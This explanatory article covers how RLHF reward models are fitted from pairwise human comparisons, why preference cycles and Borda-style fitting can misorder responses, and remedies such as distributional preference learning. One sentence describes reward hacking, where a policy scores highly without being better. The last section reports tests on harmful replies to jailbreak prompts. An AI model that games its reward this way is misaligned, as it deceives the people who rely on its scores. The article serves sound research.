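# Counterexamples to reward modelling in preference optimisation

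## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and what counts as a counterexample

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Annotators compare answers in pairs, a reward model learns from their choices to score each answer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The score is a single number, but human comparisons do not always fit on a single scale. A counterexample to reward modelling is a small constructed case in which they do not fit. It specifies a prompt, a handful of responses and a set of preferences, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

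### The training pipeline

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled up the older idea of learning rewards from comparisons to modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and chose the better clip. OpenAI later applied the same method to text in its InstructGPT models, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the steps.

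The researchers first trained the model to imitate answers that people had written. About 40 contractors also ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs (six pairs from four responses, 36 from nine). They fitted a reward model to those pairs, using 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores. Any two of the contractors who labelled the training data agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward model learns from a fair amount of disagreement even when annotators are trained and screened. RLHF is now one of several stages that follow a model's initial training, but Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still presents this kind of reward model as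 the standard one.

Suppose the prompt is "Is it safe to run every day?" Response A is a one-line yes, B is a balanced paragraph, and C is a long list of warnings. The preference probability P(y ≻ y' | x) is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y' for prompt x. If 55% of annotators prefer A to B, then P(A ≻ B | x) is 0.55.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and its loss

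A reward model is a function r(x, y) that gives each response to a prompt one number. Something has to connect those numbers to people's choices, and in RLHF that is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for paired comparisons:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of annotators will prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

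To fit the reward, developers minimise the log-loss. Write y⁺ for the response that the annotator chose and y⁻ for the one that the annotator rejected. The loss is the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. When annotators disagree about a pair, no score gap fits all their labels, so the fitted gap is a compromise between them.

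Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe one set of assumptions about people that leads to the formula. They assume that every response has one fixed value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, annotators who disagree are judging the same quantity with different errors. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that people may instead want different things, in which case fitting one reward to their choices is a way of counting votes. Much of the vocabulary of the counterexamples therefore comes from voting theory.

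Comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to the running question changes neither the differences between scores nor the predicted probabilities. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within prompts can't show that a response scoring 3 on one question is better than a response scoring 1 on another. The InstructGPT researchers chose the constant by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

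### From reward to policy

The language model in training is a policy: for each prompt it defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over the responses that the policy generates. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

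For a given reward the best policy has a closed form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

To prove this, let π* be the distribution on the right, divided by its total Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π* into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π*. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels, so the freedom in the reward does not affect the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues also invert this formula to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

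Here β is the weight of the penalty, so a large β keeps the policy close to its reference. Some authors, including Halpern and colleagues, define β as the inverse of this weight, so a large β in their notation lets the policy move far from its reference.

A small difference in reward can produce a large difference in behaviour. If 55% of annotators prefer A to B, the fitted reward gap is 0.20. If the reference policy produces only those two responses, equally often, the trained policy produces A 55% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 0.1.

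### What a reward can get right

The most demanding standard is exact representation, meaning that the reward reproduces every preference probability through the Bradley–Terry formula. With two responses, this is possible whenever the preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer A, and let d be the gap r(A) − r(B). The expected loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). Its slope in d is σ(d) − p, so the minimum is where σ(d) = p, which gives d = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference. For p = 0.55, this is the 0.20 above. If annotators unanimously prefer A, so that p = 1, no finite gap minimises the loss, which keeps falling as d grows.

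With two responses, reward modelling can therefore fail only if the reward is restricted in some extra way. For example, a reward model that uses only the length of a response would give two equally long responses the same score and predict an even split, whatever the annotators preferred.

With three responses, the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Xing (2026) proves the general condition in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. If the comparisons link all the responses, an exact reward exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of compared responses, and that reward is unique up to a constant.

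Ordinary preferences violate this condition. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators want a short answer and rank A ≻ B ≻ C, while the other 40 want the warnings and rank C ≻ B ≻ A. Every pair then splits 60 to 40, with log-odds of 0.41. A reward that fits the A–B and B–C splits must put A ahead of C by 0.81, which predicts that 69% prefer A to C, when only 60% do. If annotators see the three pairs equally often, minimising the log-loss gives scores of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. These predict 57% for the neighbouring pairs and 63% for A over C, instead of 60% for each.

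These scores still rank the majority-preferred response higher in every pair, which is all that ordinal representation requires. No reward can do this when the majorities form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Even when a correctly ordered reward exists, training with the log-loss can produce a different one.

An even weaker requirement is that the right response get the highest score. This is enough for a developer who uses only the highest-scoring response from a fixed list. The usual standard for "right" is the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, though some sets of preferences have none.

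Users interact with the trained policy, and Halpern and colleagues argue that the reward matters only through it. Sun and colleagues argue that the reward only needs to rank responses correctly for this purpose, since any increasing transformation of the true reward still identifies the better response. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best response from a list, but the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective also depends exponentially on the sizes of the reward gaps. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, a reward gap of 0.2 in A's favour gives A 88% of the responses, while a gap of 1 gives it more than 99.9%. The result also depends on the reference policy. If it produces A only 1% of the time and B the other 99%, the gap of 0.2 raises A to just 7%, even though A has the higher reward.

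Exact representation implies the correct order, which implies the correct top response. Neither the order nor the top response determines how often the policy gives each response. Even with an exact reward, those frequencies also depend on β and the reference policy. A claim that reward modelling "fails" on some example is hard to assess without knowing which of these standards the example violates.

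### What a counterexample consists of

A complete counterexample specifies a prompt, a finite set of responses, a preference probability for every pair, and how often annotators see each pair. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that minimising the log-loss is equivalent to minimising the average divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears. If some reward reproduces every preference probability exactly, every divergence can be zero and the weights make no difference. Otherwise, an error on a common pair adds more to the loss than a similar error on a rare one, so the same preferences can yield different rewards when the pair frequencies change.

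An appendix to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a small example with four responses. Each entry below is the probability that an annotator prefers the row's response to the column's, except in the last column, which gives each response's share of the model's output.

| | a | b | c | d | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.491 | 0.414 | 0.126 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.509 | – | 0.356 | 0.980 | 0.5 |
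| c | 0.586 | 0.644 | – | 0.056 | 0.3 |
| d | 0.874 | 0.020 | 0.944 | – | 0.1 |

The example compares the group {a, b} with the group {c, d}. The log-odds, averaged over pairs with one member from each group and weighted by the shares, favour a and b, but the reward that minimises the log-loss gives c and d the higher average score. This conflict arises because 98% of annotators prefer b to d, which is a log-odds of 3.9. Without that pair, the average log-odds would also favour c and d. No reward could agree with every majority preference here, because majorities prefer b to d, d to c and c to b.

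Authors normally state such examples in the population limit, which assumes unlimited comparisons and lets every response have its own freely chosen score. Sun and colleagues note, however, that a typical data set compares each response only once, giving N/2 comparisons for N responses, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Real reward models can work with so few comparisons because one network scores every response and applies what it learns from one to others. The population limit removes both the shortage of data and the benefit of a shared network, leaving only the objective. If the reward that optimises the objective is wrong in this limit, neither more annotators nor a larger network will correct it. Results in this limit don't show how a particular network trained on a particular data set will behave. Some counterexamples keep the unlimited data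 but restrict the form of the reward, to isolate the effect of the restriction.

Reward hacking is a different problem that arises in policy training, when the policy learns to produce responses that score highly without being better. Label noise, where recorded choices differ from what annotators really prefer, is also different, because a counterexample stipulates the true preference probabilities. Too little data causes errors that shrink as comparisons accumulate, but the failures that concern Xing persist "with unlimited data and no optimization pressure".

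## Preference cycles that no reward can order

The smallest case that no reward can order has three responses. In the daily running example, these are the one-line yes (A), the balanced paragraph (B) and the long list of warnings (C). A third of annotators rank A ≻ B ≻ C, a third rank B ≻ C ≻ A, and a third rank C ≻ A ≻ B. Every annotator is consistent, but two of the three groups put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The table gives the probability that an annotator prefers the row's response to the column's.

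| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | – |

These majorities form a Condorcet cycle. A reward that agreed with all of them would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which would make r(A) greater than itself. A ranking can match at most two of the three majorities. This argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds whatever formula connects scores to choices.

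A stronger test also uses the sizes of the majorities. By Xing's condition, an exact reward exists only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. In the cycle example, each log-odds is log 2, or 0.69, so the total is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) call this total the cycle sum in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* and calculate it for the same preferences. Every Condorcet cycle fails the test because all the log-odds around it are positive. Some preferences without a cycle also fail, such as the earlier 60–40 split between A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ B ≻ A, whose cycle sum is 0.41.

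### What training does with a cycle

Minimising the log-loss still produces a reward, even when no reward is right. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a condition that identifies it: the fitted reward must predict each response's average win rate correctly, where the average runs over opponents drawn from the sampled responses. If annotators see the three pairs equally often, the slope of the loss with respect to r(A) is proportional to

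[σ(r(A) − r(B)) − P(A ≻ B)] + [σ(r(A) − r(C)) − P(A ≻ C)],

and it must be zero at the minimum. The two true probabilities for A are 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 1. The same holds for B and C. Equal scores predict 1/2 and 1/2, which also add up to 1, so a constant reward satisfies the condition for all three responses. The loss is strictly convex in the score gaps, so no other reward does as well.

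The reward that best fits the cycle therefore scores all three responses equally and predicts an even split on every pair. Its loss is log 2, or 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of log-loss when the logarithm is natural). A predictor that used the true probabilities would average 0.637, so the constant reward has an excess loss of about 0.057 nats per comparison. Fitting two of the pairs exactly would be worse. Scores of 2 log 2, log 2 and 0 for A, B and C give the right probabilities for A over B and B over C, but they predict that only 20% of annotators prefer C to A, when two thirds do. That error raises the average excess loss to 0.170 nats.

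A more expressive network can't reduce the excess loss of 0.057 nats. Dong and colleagues split this loss into information that the network discards by treating different responses as identical, and a remainder that arises because no scores fit the preferences that are left. If the network treats A and C as identical, the remaining preferences average out to even splits, and the whole 0.057 counts as discarded information. If it distinguishes all three responses, it discards nothing, and the whole 0.057 comes from the cycle.

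A constant reward also leaves the policy at its reference, since a constant cancels out of the optimal policy. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) applies the KL-penalised update repeatedly, using each round's policy as the next round's reference. With a constant reward, every round would return the policy it began with, so two-thirds majorities on every pair would not change the model's behaviour.

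This outcome depends on the exact symmetry of the example. Suppose 40% of annotators rank A ≻ B ≻ C and 30% hold each of the other two rankings. The majority preferences still form a cycle, with 70% preferring A to B, 70% B to C, and 60% C to A. The fitted scores are now about 0.13, 0 and −0.13. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces the three responses equally often, the trained policy produces A 75% of the time and C only 5%, although most annotators prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues describe the extreme case with no KL penalty, where a slight change in the sizes of the groups switches the policy from always giving one response to always giving another.

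### Where cycles come from

Cycles can arise when developers pool annotators who are each consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example in which every annotator has a definite score for every response. With their three responses relabelled A, B and C, the scores are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Annotator 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Annotator 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Annotator 1 ranks C ≻ A ≻ B, annotator 2 ranks B ≻ C ≻ A, and annotator 3 ranks A ≻ B ≻ C, which together reproduce the cycle example. A reward function can represent each annotator's ranking, but not the pooled comparisons. The annotators' scores average 5 for every response, so the constant reward agrees with the average in this case.

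A single person can also produce a cycle by weighing several attributes. The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that we should expect circular preferences when people judge by numerous criteria. Suppose one annotator cares about brevity, which favours A, then B, then C; accuracy, which favours B, then C, then A; and how clearly the answer tells the runner what to do, which favours C, then A, then B. If the annotator treats the criteria like voters and always picks the response that wins on two of the three, the choices are A over B, B over C and C over A. May asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, and 17 of them had circular preferences. Amos Tversky's better-known experiments followed in 1969.

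If every annotator judged the responses in the running example this way, all three preferences would be unanimous. The best-fitting reward would still be constant, because each response would beat one rival and lose to the other. This reward would predict an even split on pairs where everyone agrees, giving a loss of 0.69 nats per comparison instead of 0.057. Separating the annotators into groups would resolve the pooled cycle, but it would not help here because every annotator would have the same cycle.

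Policies can form a preference cycle even when the individual responses are perfectly ordered. Munos and colleagues take nine responses, numbered 1 to 9, and assume that everyone prefers the higher number. One policy produces 2, 4 and 9 equally often, a second does the same with 1, 6 and 8, and a third with 3, 5 and 7. They compare two policies by drawing one response from each.

| Comparison | Winning pairings | Win rate |
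|---|---|---|
| {2, 4, 9} against {1, 6, 8} | 2 and 4 each beat 1; 9 beats all three | 5/9 |
| {1, 6, 8} against {3, 5, 7} | 6 beats 3 and 5; 8 beats all three | 5/9 |
| {3, 5, 7} against {2, 4, 9} | 3 beats 2; 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4 | 5/9 |

Mathematicians know this pattern from non-transitive dice. The numbers themselves are a correct reward over responses, under which all three policies average 5, so the pattern is not a counterexample to such a reward. But no single score per policy can predict which policy wins head to head. Developers who rank whole models by win rate therefore face this problem even if their reward model is perfect.

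### When a correctly ordered reward exists

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward can score the majority-preferred response higher in every pair of responses if and only if the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. The result assumes that no pair splits annotators exactly evenly.

One direction follows by the same argument as the three-response example. If y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and so on until the last response beats y₁, a reward that ordered every pair correctly would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > … > r(y₁), which is impossible.

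For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. Start from any response, and whenever a majority prefers another response to the current one, move to that response. This walk never returns to an earlier response, because that would complete a cycle. Since there are finitely many responses, it must stop at one that no other beats. There are no even splits, so this response beats all the others and is a Condorcet winner. Give it the highest score, set it aside and repeat the procedure with the remaining responses. Each response then scores higher than those remaining when it was set aside, all of which it beats, so the resulting reward agrees with every majority.

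Checking every set of three responses is enough to detect whether a cycle of any length exists. Suppose the shortest cycle had more than three members, so that y₁ beats y₂, and so on up to y_k, which beats y₁. If y_k beats y₂, leaving out y₁ gives a shorter cycle. If y₂ beats y_k, then y₁, y₂ and y_k form a cycle of three. Either way a shorter cycle exists, which contradicts the assumption. OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine responses at a time for InstructGPT, and a set of nine has 84 triples to check.

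The theorem concerns ordinal representation, a weak requirement that Liu and colleagues chose so that the negative result would be strong. If a cycle exists, no scoring rule can order the responses to match the preferences. The positive result is correspondingly weak, since it guarantees neither an exact reward nor that training will find the correct order.

The theorem also doesn't measure how much a cycle matters, and Liu and colleagues list the size of the resulting error as an open question. Dong and colleagues partly answer it with a lower bound on the excess loss that grows with the square of the cycle sum. If three majorities of 51%, 51% and 54% form a cycle, the cycle sum is only 0.24. The best reward then misses each probability by about 2 percentage points, which adds less than 0.001 nats to the loss per comparison. No reward can order these responses correctly, but a developer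 would lose very little by using the best one.

### How likely a cycle is

If three annotators each rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle with probability 1/18, or 5.6%. There are 6³ = 216 ways to assign rankings to the annotators. A cycle occurs only when they hold A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B, one each, or the three reversed rankings. Each set of three rankings can be assigned to the annotators in six ways, so 12 of the 216 assignments produce a cycle.

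More annotators raise this probability only slightly. For a random ranking, each of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" is true half the time, but any two of them have a correlation of −1/3, because no consistent ranking satisfies all three. Liu and colleagues use this to show that the three vote counts for a large panel approach a joint normal distribution. The probability that all three statements win majorities is then 1/8 − 3·arcsin(1/3)/(4π), or 4.4%. Including the reverse cycle doubles this to 8.8%. They also ran simulations that instead assumed every division of the population among the six rankings is equally likely, and found cycles in about 6% of cases.

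Adding responses has a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three annotators rank n responses uniformly at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. For three annotators, this follows from dividing the responses into ⌊n/3⌋ separate triples. Each triple forms a cycle with probability 1/18, independently of the others, so the probability that none does is (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋.

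| Number of responses | Probability of a cycle is at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 9 | 16% |
| 30 | 44% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 300 | 99.7% |

These figures understate the true probability because the proof uses only triples that share no responses. Nine responses contain 84 triples, of which an average of 4.7 would form cycles, but the proof uses only three.

A cycle becomes nearly certain only if the number of responses grows, and some later work reports this incorrectly. Dong and colleagues, for example, describe the result as showing that adding annotators makes a cycle nearly certain. With three responses and random rankings, the probability of a cycle never gets close to one, however many annotators take part.

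Uniformly random rankings are unrealistic, since they imply that no response is better than any other. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. An annotator ranks the responses from best to worst by repeatedly picking one of those remaining, with probability proportional to its weight. The probability of a cycle still approaches one exponentially as responses are added, provided the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest stays below a fixed limit. The constants now depend on that limit and on the number of annotators.

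The Luce model weakens the case against reward models because it gives the population of annotators an exact reward. Under this model, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y' is the weight of y divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each response's reward equal to the logarithm of its weight, so the population's preferences contain no cycles. The same holds for uniformly random rankings, where every pair splits evenly and a constant reward is exact. The cycles in the theorem come from treating the votes of a small panel as the preferences of the whole population.

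If the number of responses is fixed and their weights differ, adding annotators makes the majorities settle into the order of the weights, and cycles disappear. Consistent with this, when no weight is more than twice another, the proof's lower bound on the probability of a cycle within a given triple is 1/13,824 for three annotators but less than 10⁻⁵⁵ for 40. The true probability is much higher when there are many responses, since some of their weights must then be nearly equal, but the resulting cycles are mostly among responses of almost the same quality. The theorem therefore matters most when the goal is to satisfy the annotators themselves, for instance if a company wants to satisfy its own 40 contractors and nobody else.

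Real rankings are also correlated in ways that can rule out cycles. Responses A, B and C run from least to most cautious. Someone who likes one level of caution best, and likes responses less the further they are from it, will never rank B last. If nobody ranks B last, everyone who prefers A to B must rank A ≻ B ≻ C, so a majority for A over B is also a majority for A over C, which rules out the cycle in the example. The same reasoning with A and C exchanged rules out the reverse cycle. The example therefore depends on the third of annotators who rank C ≻ A ≻ B, because they want either the full warnings or a plain yes and dislike the compromise. Such people may well exist, but drawing rankings at random makes their ranking as common as any other.

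Assuming a fixed limit on the weights is also restrictive. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, the worst response still beats the best in one comparison out of eleven, however many responses there are. A pool that includes gibberish would break this limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few responses, whereas their result concerns many. They study large numbers because a language model can generate an unlimited number of responses to a prompt.

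Even a certain cycle may not affect the response that matters most. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which each entry is the probability that an annotator prefers the row's response to the column's:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | – | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y₂ | 0.49 | – | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y₃ | 0.54 | 0.49 | – | 0.49 |
| y₄ | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

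Majorities prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, so no reward can order all four responses correctly. But y₄ beats each of the others, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It also has the highest average win rate, 52%, so a reward fitted to equally frequent pairs gives it the top score. A developer who needs only the best response gets the right one despite the cycle.

As the number of responses grows, cycles become common much faster than Condorcet winners become rare. With three annotators and random rankings of n responses, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner only about ten times less likely. When there is no winner, a cycle must exist among the leading responses, and if a policy always gives the same response, a majority would prefer another. Liu and colleagues recommend replacing the reward in this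 case with a method that can mix several responses.

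## Preferences without cycles that the fitted reward still ranks wrongly

Training with the log-loss can put responses in a different order even when a correctly ordered reward exists. Suppose 100 annotators rank the same three responses to the same prompt, the one-line yes (A), the balanced paragraph (B) and the long list of warnings (C). If 50 rank A ≻ B ≻ C, 5 rank A ≻ C ≻ B, and 45 rank B ≻ C ≻ A, then 55 annotators prefer A to both B and C, and 95 prefer B to C. A is the Condorcet winner, and any reward with r(A) > r(B) > r(C) agrees with every majority.

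If annotators see the three pairs equally often, the reward that minimises the log-loss is about 0.89 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first.

| Comparison | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| B over C | 0.95 | 0.79 |

A is preferred to B 55% of the time, but the fitted reward predicts that B is preferred to A 61% of the time. All three predictions are off by 16 percentage points, because the fitted reward must match each response's average win rate. The two errors that involve A must therefore cancel, and the same holds for B and C.

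The 95% majority for B over C requires a score gap of 2.94, while each of A's majorities requires a gap of 0.20. A cannot be 0.20 above both B and C if B is 2.94 above C. If A is 0.20 above B, the reward predicts that 96% prefer A to C, when only 55% do, and such overconfidence greatly increases the log-loss. The fitted reward has an excess loss of 0.070 nats per comparison. Any reward that scores A at least as high as B has an excess loss of at least 0.081, so the wrong order fits the data better. By this measure, the compromise example is further from the Bradley–Terry model than the cycle example, whose excess loss was 0.057.

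With β = 1 and a reference policy that produces the three responses equally often, the trained policy produces A 34% of the time, B 52% and C 14%. With β = 0.1, it produces B 99% of the time, although most annotators prefer A to B.

### The fitted reward follows Borda scores

A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the sampled responses. If we leave out comparisons of a response with itself, A scores (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55, B scores (0.45 + 0.95)/2 = 0.70, and C scores (0.45 + 0.05)/2 = 0.25. The fitted reward also ranks B first, then A, then C. This follows from a theorem that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores in the population limit.

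To prove it, suppose that both responses in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution D. The slope of the loss with respect to r(y) has the same form as in the cycle example, now averaged over opponents z. It is proportional to

D(y) · E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

This must be zero at the minimum, which gives

Borda(y) = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

Let f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))]. Every response is compared against the same distribution of responses, so Borda(y) = f(r(y)) for every y. Since σ is strictly increasing, so is f, and one response therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward. Self-comparisons count as even splits, and leaving out self-comparisons does not change the order when all responses are equally common.

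The proof needs a minimum at finite scores, which may not exist if annotators are unanimous about a pair. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) handles this case by adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores. The penalty adds a multiple of t to f, which is still increasing, so the theorem still holds. The proof also relies on the logistic curve. With another curve, such as the normal cumulative distribution function, the slope of the loss weights each error by an amount that depends on the score gap, and the fitted scores need not follow the Borda order. Borda scores also depend on which opponents developers sample.

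Ernst Zermelo derived the proof's equation in 1929, long before RLHF. *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) recounts that he used his method to rate the players of the 1924 New York chess tournament. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. When all the players meet equally often, the ratings put them in the same order as the points table. B is like a player who loses narrowly to A but wins the tournament by beating C almost every time.

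Halpern and colleagues trace this history and note that the early authors assumed the Bradley–Terry model was true. They credit the closest earlier version of the theorem to Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied the theorem to RLHF.

### How large a majority protects the winner

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) criticises Elo ratings using a family of games that includes the compromise example. Player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. Both probabilities exceed one half, so the game has no cycles. Bertrand and colleagues fit Elo ratings by minimising the same log-loss as a reward model, and find that player 2 is rated above player 1 when γ is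 close to 0.5 and δ is close to 1. The compromise example has γ = 0.55 and δ = 0.95.

Player 1 has a Borda score of γ and player 2 has (1 − γ + δ)/2, so the Borda theorem implies that the ratings put player 2 first exactly when δ > 3γ − 1.

| Player 1's win rate (γ) | Player 2 is rated first if δ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 2/3 or more | never |

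The compromise example therefore holds for a range of percentages. With A's majorities at 55%, the fitted reward would still put B first if only 66% of annotators preferred B to C. A's majorities would have to be nearly two thirds for A to stay first regardless of how many annotators preferred B to C.

With more responses, the Condorcet winner needs larger margins to be certain of ranking first. In the worst case, a rival always beats every other response except the winner. If there are n equally common responses, the winner is therefore certain to rank first only if it beats each of the others with probability above (n − 1)/n, which is 89% for nine responses. It can never rank last, because its Borda score is above one half, the average over all responses.

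Bertrand and colleagues credit Nihar Shah and Martin Wainwright with noticing similar limits in 2017. Their own method gives each player two numbers, u and v, and player i beats player j with probability σ(u_i v_j − v_i u_j). For three players, this can reproduce any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. In the compromise example, the pairs (0.20, 0.07) for A, (2.94, 2) for B and (0, 1) for C give A a 55% chance of beating B, A a 55% chance of beating C, and B a 95% chance of beating C. When every v is positive, the ratio u/v orders the players correctly. Here it is about 2.9 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. The ratio is not a Bradley–Terry reward, because the differences between players' ratios don't determine the preference probabilities. On real games, the method predicted results better than Elo did.

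### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace such failures to hidden context, meaning information that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. In the compromise example, the hidden context is which of the three groups an annotator belongs to. Hidden context can also be the criterion the annotator applied, a circumstance such as the date, or a passing error of judgement.

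One of their examples is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but very harmful to the students who need the money. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 points, but the fitted reward is 1.39 lower for the response with the information than for the one without it.

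In that example, the majority prefers the response with the lower average value, but the fitted reward can also rank responses wrongly when majorities and averages agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which 60% of annotators value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The averages are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. Majorities support the same order, with 60% preferring a to b, 60% preferring a to c, and 90% preferring b to c. The fitted reward nevertheless puts b first. These preferences belong to Bertrand and colleagues' family, with γ = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, which puts δ just past the boundary of 0.8.

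Under mild conditions, the fitted reward does rank responses by average value if each annotator's value for a response is the response's average value plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. In the compromise example, the distributions differ because A divides annotators much more than B does. 55 annotators rank A first and 45 rank it last, while 95 rank B first or second.

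The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ(y) and a standard deviation s(y), and its loss on a comparison is

−log Φ((μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻)) / √(s(y⁺)² + s(y⁻)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Another version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement, so it does not shrink to zero as comparisons accumulate. Developers can then rank responses by their means or, if they want to avoid responses that some annotators strongly dislike, by a low percentile.

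In the compromise example, means of 13.4, 1.64 and 0 for A, B and C, with standard deviations of 100, 0.71 and 0.71, predict the three majorities to the nearest percentage point. A larger spread for A would fit slightly better. Ranking by the mean gives A, B, C, which is the majority order. Ranking by the 1st percentile gives B, C, A, which puts A below the list of warnings even though 55% of annotators prefer A to it. The method shows that A is divisive, but developers still have to decide how much that should count against it.

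Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, in which annotators judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts largely showed which criterion applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models on the resulting data and tested them on 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

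| Reward model | Harmful reply scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
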